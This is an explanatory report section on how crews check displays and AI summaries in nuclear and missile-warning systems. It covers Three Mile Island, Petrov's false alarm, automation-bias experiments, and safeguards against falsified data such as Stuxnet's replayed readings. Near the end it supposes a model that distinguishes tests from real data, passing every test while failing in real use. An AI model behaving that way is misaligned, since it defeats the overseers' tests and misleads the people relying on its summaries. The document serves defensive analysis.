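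The comparison also has to use channels the attacker hasn't reached. If a model receives all its data through one compromised server, it can compare 300 sensors and find that they agree, even if the readings are false. Combining more sources on that server makes it a more valuable target, because an intruder could falsify the data, the comparison and the summary together. An AI would be much harder to deceive if it checked for contradictions from a separate computer with its own connections to some of the sensors, and the crew could keep their existing displays.

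## Do people check what a display or a summary tells them?

Keeping the old displays next to an AI summary helps only if someone checks the displays and believes them. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators had several readings that contradicted a lamp on their control panel, but for more than two hours they missed what the readings meant or attributed them to harmless causes.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

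At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, so the staff didn't know they were losing water.

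The indicator was a lamp that lit up when electric power was opening the valve. When the power went off, so did the lamp, and the operators assumed the valve had closed. But the lamp going out showed only that the control system had sent a command to close, because no sensor measured the valve's position. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, counts this among the root causes of the accident and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy. The panel hid a danger even though nobody had tampered with it.

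The staff also had no instrument that measured the water covering the reactor core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. They judged the level from the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. The water in that tank rose even while the reactor was losing coolant, and the operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely. About four and a half minutes into the accident, an operator shut off one of the two emergency pumps adding water and cut back the other.

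Other readings pointed to the open valve. The plant's written procedures said that a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the pipe below the valve meant the valve was open, and that morning the pipe reached 285°F (141°C). But one of the valves had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe normally read close to 200°F, and the shift supervisor put the higher reading down to leftover heat. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building, but about 100 alarms had already gone off in the first few minutes.

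The crew finally closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. It isn't clear whose idea this was. It may have come from a supervisor arriving for the next shift, who hadn't spent two hours believing that the relief valve was shut, but one operator testified that the crew had run out of other things to try. Part of the core melted, though the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

The pipe's temperature didn't depend on the lamp, so the operators could use it to check the lamp. They did read the temperature, but the check failed because they had become used to a high reading.

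### Why Petrov doubted the computer

Four years later a Soviet officer faced the opposite problem, a display reporting a danger that didn't exist. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the centre that ran the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A computer there reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But they could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which didn't confirm the launches. Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false.

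The most likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line at that moment. High clouds above the field could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, where it would have looked like hot missile exhaust.

Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning, and they vary in strength:

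- Five missiles were too few, because an American first strike would have involved hundreds. This was sensible, but it only works against an implausible false alarm. The simulated mass attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 would have passed this test.
- A surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year.
- The satellite system was new and had a record of errors.
- The alert looked too good. Petrov told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and that it was suspicious for this one to have passed them all with the highest reliability rating.
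- Radar operators had seen nothing. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the radars would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later, so their silence was weak evidence at first.

The lack of confirmation in the satellite picture was probably the best evidence, because the picture was closer to the raw data than the computer's assessment was.

In a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, Petrov said he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure that the warning was false, and he later told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50. His decision is therefore poor evidence that officers can reliably recognise a false warning. Petrov also thought, though nobody can test this, that others on his team would have raised the alarm, because they were professional soldiers and he was the only one with a civilian education.

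The popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by refusing to pass on the warning is also doubtful. Podvig thinks the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, so higher command centres had both the warning and Petrov's opinion of it. They would probably have recognised the error anyway. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating. On a warning alone, leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order later. Podvig calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Chatham House also says Petrov's report may have prevented this preliminary command, and thinks his experience of patchy warning systems guided his intuition.

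Podvig describes an incident in the mid-1970s in which a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake, although some may have learned this from one another rather than judging independently.

### Acting on a false report and missing a silent one

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong information from a machine, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

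Petrov avoided an error of commission. The operators at Three Mile Island made one when they cut the emergency water because of a misleading level reading. They also made an error of omission when they left the backup valve open because nothing on the panel indicated that they should close it.

A fabricated attack works only if people make an error of commission by acting on the false information, and it gives them details to check, as the NORAD crews did in 1979 and 1980. Concealment, as at Natanz, relies on errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because a normal-looking screen gives them no particular reason to check it.

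Checking a quiet screen also takes far more work than checking doubtful events. At the 1980 rate of about twelve doubtful events a day, a five-minute check on each would take an hour a day. To catch a hidden attack within ten minutes, a crew would have to check the quiet screen every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. At five minutes each, those checks would take twelve hours a day, and practically all of them would find nothing. It would be hard for anyone to keep doing this carefully for years.

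### Cadets, students and enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the most relevant recent experiment, tested errors of commission. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, limited to people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets took the same test in May 2025 for a tiny amount of course credit.

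Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. They gave an answer, then usually received advice and could keep their answer or change it. The advice was attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in training. Whether the advice was right was random.

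In the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the answer from the picture, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9 percent (20 of 516). Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates for only the trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. These rates were 18.2 percent for the public (95 percent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 percent for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1), higher mainly because they leave out the trials with correct advice. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61 percent lower than the public's.

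This is a large difference, but the experiment can't show that military training caused it. The cadets knew more about AI, took the test three years later and came from one country. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to a machine's, so some of the public's switching may not have been bias. The statistical adjustment should remove part of this problem, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

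The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was no more accurate when it came with that description, so the result also suggests that a system's good reputation can sway trained people even when the system is wrong.

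Both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. Judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. Distrust can still be deadly, and Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from the ship's combat system.

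Kahn and colleagues say they couldn't test errors of omission. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer, so the experiment didn't measure what people do when a machine fails to warn them.

### Pathologists against the clock

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task, this time seeing estimates from a real AI system, which made substantial errors on about half the images. In both sessions, the specialists had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

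The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold used in genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7 percent, people who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Correct advice fixed a wrong answer in 29 cases.

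Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The errors were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 points against 19.4, but they varied so much that, with so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more when hurried. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. More experienced specialists relied on it less.

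Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made weeks apart. Like the test at West Point, this one measured whether advice could overturn a judgement people had already made, but an officer who reads a summary first may never form a separate judgement.

Whether people correct a mistake depends on the effort it takes as well as the time they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

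### Do readers notice what a summary leaves out?

Doctors already read AI summaries of patients' records, which provides some evidence on omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 written comments from ten physicians. Most were positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. They could report only the problems they noticed, so if they overlooked some omissions, the true share was higher.

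An omission is also harder to catch than an invented statement. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, explains that readers can question an invented statement because it is on the page, but they have to recognise for themselves what is missing. Checking can work very well. In a study of notes produced by speech recognition, human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, which could use up about half the time a President has to decide.

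Clinicians can also compare a summary with the original record. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary with the plausible but false statement that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. A clinician caught the error by checking the full record, which showed that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well.

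### How much like a warning crew were these people?

| | Kahn and colleagues | Rosbach and colleagues | Missile-warning crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge | 7 or 10 seconds | 10 seconds, or no limit | A few minutes |
| Source for checking | The picture itself | The picture itself | Other sensors, and staff at other sites |
| How often the AI was wrong | About half the time | Large errors on about half the images | Rarely, for a system in regular use |
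| Cost of a mistake | None | None for any patient | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Help from colleagues | None | None | Several command posts on a conference call |
| Error tested | Acting on wrong advice | Acting on wrong advice | Both kinds matter |

Some of these differences suggest that a crew would do better than the people in the experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the other studies used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Warning officers are trained, care about the answer and can consult one another.

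But crews may check an AI less if it is rarely wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Petrov's scepticism came partly from working with an unreliable system. A crew whose AI summary had been right every day for five years would have much less reason to be sceptical. The experiments can't show how such a crew would behave, because the advice in them was often wrong.

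None of these experiments tested people with a display that raised no alarms for months and then failed to show something. They therefore provide very little evidence about concealment, even though the participants who accepted wrong advice could have checked it by looking at the picture again.

In the harder rounds at West Point, participants couldn't see one of the aircraft's identifying features at all, so they couldn't confirm the advice by looking. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias, which was reasonable, because people can't be blamed for not checking what they have no way to check. An officer who reads "no activity" and can't see the sensor data can't check the report either, however careful that officer is.

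## Which safeguards would expose a false display or summary?

The most complete check on a false display is a second instrument with its own wiring and dial, because its reading can differ from the screen's wherever the falsification happened. Other safeguards protect only part of the route from the sensor to the operator. They can work well together, unless they all depend on one computer that the attacker controls. AI summaries need extra safeguards, mainly because readers can't easily notice what a summary leaves out.

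Bulusu explains why no single defence is enough. Software that checks whether a controller is running the right program won't detect that someone has made a sensor give false readings, and software that compares sensors may miss an attack on the machinery itself. The table shows where each safeguard helps, assuming it works as intended and somebody looks at the result.

| Safeguard | False sensor or calibration | False data from the controller | Tampering on the network | False display software |
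|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor with its own display | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Readings signed at the sensor | No help | Exposes it, if a clean computer checks | Exposes it, if a clean computer checks | Exposes it, if a clean computer checks |
| One-way data link | No help | Blocks one way in | Blocks one way in | Blocks one way in |
| Run switch and program checks | Only if the checks include the calibration | Prevents or exposes a changed program | No help | No help |
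| Diverse or analogue backup display | Only if it has its own sensor | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Call to the sensor site | Only if staff there can see the fault | Exposes changes made after the site | Exposes changes made after the site | Exposes it |

### Separate instruments

At Natanz, a mechanical gauge on a pipe would have shown the rising pressure whatever the malware did to the calibration, the controller or the screen. But somebody would have had to read it during the roughly two hours an attack lasted. Covering all 15 stages in each of the six cascades that a controller could manage would have taken 90 gauges, although a few near the feed point might have been enough for spot checks.

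Extra instruments also break. When a gauge and a screen disagree, the staff have to decide which to believe, and a plant that stops for every disagreement will lose production to faulty gauges.

For missile warning, a separate sensor may mean another satellite or radar, which costs far more than a gauge. A direct line from an existing sensor to each command post is cheaper, and such lines helped to expose the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. But a direct line can't expose a false measurement by the sensor itself.

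### Signing each reading

A digital signature is a number that a device calculates from a message and a secret key. If a sensor signed its readings, anyone who changed one on its way to the screen would need the key to produce a matching signature. The signature would also have to cover the time of the measurement. Otherwise, the 21 snapshots Stuxnet recorded could have carried genuine signatures and passed the check each time Stuxnet replayed them.

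A digital signature exposes only changes made to a reading after it was signed. If Langner is right about the false calibration, the small pressure controllers at Natanz would have put valid signatures on false pressures. The computer that checks the signatures must also be free of malware, because infected display software could mark any reading as verified.

Signatures would be harder to use at warning centres, which combine reports from several sites into a new one. The original signatures don't match the combined report, so the centre would have to send the signed originals with it. Engineers would also need to adapt or replace old sensors and manage a key for each. An expired key could make a true reading look false during an attack.

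### One-way links

A one-way link is hardware that lets data leave a protected network but not enter it. Managers can follow a plant's readings from the office without giving an intruder on the office network a route to the controllers. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for staff who review digital reactor systems, describes such hardware as one acceptable way to keep intruders out of safety equipment.

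The link doesn't check the data it carries, so false readings pass through it like any others. It also prevents remote repairs, so engineers have to bring in software on a laptop or a USB stick, which is probably how Stuxnet reached Natanz. *After Stuxnet* (Van Dine, 2017) blames the infection partly on too much trust in air gaps, which completely separate a network from the outside world.

Unal and Lewis (2018), in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, likewise want nuclear forces to stop relying on air gaps. One of their examples is an experiment that got data out of an isolated computer through the sound of its cooling fans. That shows how secrets can leak, but Stuxnet is much better evidence that an attacker can get false data in.

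### Switches and clean copies

Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to the program when set to "run". In their 2026 advisory, the FBI and its partner agencies tell organisations to keep the switch in that position except during updates. The switch is cheap, but an engineer has to visit the equipment for every update, which could mean a long drive to a remote pumping station.

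The switch also protects a program that is already malicious, so in July the agencies added that engineers should review the program before turning the switch. They recommend comparing the program, including its reusable modules and its input and output settings, with a known good copy. They also warn that a backup may contain the malicious code. Engineers need a clean computer for the comparison, because malware on an infected one may hide the malicious code, as Stuxnet did.

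### How reactor regulators handle shared faults

Reactor regulators have worked for decades on a similar problem, called common-cause failure. A reactor may have several identical computers that can each shut it down, so that it can still shut down if one breaks. But if they all contain the same software error, they can all fail at once.

The Commission approved its current policy in 2023. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* (instrumentation and control), a company that wants to install a digital system must look for such failures and analyse each one. It must then show that it can prevent or limit the failure, or that the failure adds little risk. If it can't, the plant needs different equipment that is unlikely to fail for the same reason, called a "diverse means".

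The control room must also have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and different from it. With these, operators can monitor the most important safety functions and start them by hand. The NRC gives its reviewers some fairly strict tests for such equipment:

- Diverse parts of a system must not share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could stop the safety function.
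- They must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all.
- Manual controls should connect downstream of the equipment that might fail, so that its failure can't block them.
- A manual action counts as a backup only if the company has shown that staff can perform it reliably in the time available.

The rule about shared tools is especially relevant to Stuxnet because it spread through the computers engineers used to program controllers. Two controllers from different manufacturers would not be independent if a contractor programmed both from one infected laptop. The rule about manual controls also applies to displays, but in the opposite direction. A backup display has to take its reading upstream of the equipment that might falsify it.

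The NRC's reviewers also have to consider false indications. The NRC warns that if only part of the emergency cooling starts while the panel indicates that all of it has, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if no start signal had gone out.

A company can forgo diversity if its system is simple enough to test with every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device with 40 on/off inputs has about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take 13 days to test at a million a second. With 60 inputs, testing the combinations alone would take more than 36,000 years. A language model that reads ordinary text has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

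These rules are a good model for warning systems, but they cover hidden design errors, not attacks. Two different systems are unlikely to have design errors that show up at the same moment, but an attacker can study both and strike them together. The rules don't require hardwired backup displays, so these may be digital too. A company can also propose another approach if its plant would be equally safe.

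The NRC's measure of risk is also hard to apply to sabotage. The NRC treats a common-cause failure as insignificant if it raises the chance of core damage by less than one in a million per year, with a stricter limit for a large early release of radioactivity. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a pump will break, but they have no comparable record for estimating how often a state will attack.

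### Calling the sensor site

A telephone call bypasses all the computers between a sensor site and a command centre, but the site's own data could still be false, or an impostor could answer. Crews can make impersonation harder by calling back on a known line and using codes. They also learn more by asking what the site's instruments show and when the readings last updated than by asking whether staff can confirm an attack, because the second question suggests the answer.

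The call takes time and needs someone free to answer. An open line saves dialling time but still depends on cables or radio links that an enemy could cut.

### Two channels that share a computer

Suppose each of two channels gives a false picture one time in 100. If they are independent, both give a false picture at once one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a computer they share. That computer falsifies both channels one time in 1,000. Each channel also fails on its own nine times in 1,000, so these separate failures coincide about 0.8 times in 10,000 (0.009 × 0.009). The total is about 11 joint failures in 10,000, and the shared computer causes more than nine-tenths of them.

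| Share of failures that arise in the shared computer | Both channels false, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 percent | 2 |
| 10 percent | 11 |
| 50 percent | 50 |

A third channel through the same computer hardly helps, because all three would still be false together about ten times in 10,000. If the third channel avoided the computer and was also false one time in a hundred, all three would be false together about one time in 90,000. Money is usually better spent on a separate route than on another sensor that feeds the same server.

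The calculation probably understates the danger from an attacker. Random faults in two channels will often make them disagree, which reveals the error, but someone who controls the shared computer can make them agree. An attacker who knows about that computer will also target it.

### Checking an AI summary

People who can see the raw data can check whether a model invented or omitted something in its summary, but they can't detect false readings in the data itself. The data may also be too secret to show everyone who reads the summary, or there may be too much of it to search in time.

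A model could make the search easier by linking each statement to the readings behind it. If the model invented a launch, the reader could open the link and find no readings to support it. Links help little with omissions, because a statement the model never wrote has no link.

Linking a summary to the readings also can't expose a false statement if both pass through the same compromised computer, because the false reading would match the false sentence. The crew also has to open the links, and checking ten statements at 30 seconds each would take five minutes.

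Missing and conflicting inputs need their own notice. An ordinary program, separate from the model, could list every sensor with its last reading and when it was taken. The times would expose old data, like the stopped radar's in the earlier example. An intruder who could forge the times would defeat this check, unless the sensors digitally signed them.

Crews would soon stop reading the notice if it were almost always there. If each of 300 sensors is out of service one percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be out about 95 percent of the time. The notice would be more useful if it showed which region or type of missile the remaining sensors can't cover.

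A second system can expose errors in the first if different people build it in a different way. Two language models may have been trained on much of the same text and could make the same mistake, so their similarity would have the same effect as the shared computer in the calculation. A simple rule-based program may be a better check on a language model than another language model, but it would still need its own connection to some of the sensors. The owner has to pay for both systems, and crews need to know what to do when the two disagree.

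Unannounced tests are the most direct way to find omissions. Testers could add a simulated missile track to the input and see whether the summary mentions it. If a system misses one such track in a hundred, 100 tests have a 63 percent chance of revealing the problem. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 300 tests, or ten months at one test a day.

A test checks only the equipment that the simulated data pass through. Data added just before the model would not expose a false sensor or a compromised network. Testers could add the data nearer the sensor, but more people might then mistake the test for an attack, as people did in 1979. Somebody outside the crew would have to watch every test and be able to stop the false warning from leaving the room. A model that could distinguish tests from real data might pass every test and still fail on real data.

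### What have experts proposed, and what has happened?

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative report *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) argue that technical measures alone can't provide enough confidence. They advise governments to assume that intruders may already be inside their digital nuclear systems. They also want leaders to have more time to decide, and procedures that can verify or refute warning data. Their technical proposals include keeping some equipment non-digital, using more varied components and suppliers, and making systems less complex.

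Some of these aims conflict. A second, different system gives an intruder another target and gives engineers another set of faults to understand. Van Dine also blames the infection at Natanz on the complexity of the plant's digital systems. So a simple analogue gauge, where it can do the job, may be a better backup than a second complex digital system.

Unal and Lewis, writing for Chatham House, also recommend allowing more time for decisions. They note that nuclear forces already use both digital and analogue routes for command and control. They suggest checking doubtful information against several kinds of intelligence, including what allies know. Governments could set up hotlines for cyber incidents. They want leaders themselves, not their deputies or staff, to take part in exercises with uncertain information and little time.

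Under a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, several US defence and nuclear agencies would write a common method for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it. Testers would measure how often a model makes up information when given realistic operational data. They would also test it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on the AI and its operators together. The Pentagon's AI office and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, would get seats on the council that oversees US nuclear weapons programmes.

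Before these reports, the defence law for 2018 called for a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command and control could withstand cyberattacks, according to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer. It also called for a plan for a programme to improve the security of nuclear and other important military systems. An assessment can find a shared computer, but it doesn't provide a way to bypass it. The 2025 law's policy on AI doesn't provide one either.

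Recent changes are easier to follow in civilian nuclear power. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the Commission on behalf of the NRC's staff to let companies use risk calculations to decide how much protection they need, so that in some cases they could do without any diverse automatic system. The Commission approved the request with edits in 2023. Its final text kept the separate displays and manual controls but allowed equally safe alternatives.

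In November 2026 the NRC asked for comments on draft revisions to its licensing guidance that would make digital upgrades easier. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the draft removes wording that seemed to bar companies from making digital changes to reactor protection systems under that guidance. As more protection systems become digital, operators will depend more on a working separate display.

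Many other countries started from a much weaker position. Van Dine cites a 2016 index of 47 countries that had weapons-usable nuclear material or facilities where sabotage could be serious. Twenty of them scored zero for their rules on cybersecurity at nuclear sites. The index is now ten years old and measured laws rather than compliance.

### Could more checks make a crew miss a real attack?

A crew would take ten minutes to do five two-minute checks one after another. Doing them at the same time would take two minutes but require more people.

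Each check can also be wrong. If five independent checks each have a 5 percent chance of failing to confirm a real attack, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will fail. The real figure could be much higher, because an attack might destroy sensors and cut telephone lines, so missing inputs would be most common when the warning was true. A crew trained to treat every inconsistency as a sign of deception might then dismiss a true warning.

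It helps to do as much checking as possible before there is any warning. Computers can continuously check signatures, measurement times and disagreements between sensors, and engineers can compare programs with clean copies during maintenance. That leaves only the phone calls and the reading of raw data for the last few minutes. Crews also need to treat a warning that fails a check as unconfirmed rather than false.

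Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer describe a more radical idea, which their study group debated without agreeing on. A President told of an attack could order retaliation that would begin only after a delay, such as ten hours, and perhaps only if someone had confirmed the attack. Supporters said this would leave time to cancel the order if the warning proved false. Critics feared that Presidents would give such an order too easily, that cancelling it might fail, or that news of it could leak and provoke the other side to strike.

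The delay would allow time for many of the slower checks, including visits to equipment and a full review of the raw data. But it would require a cancellation message to get through a command system that an intruder might still control.
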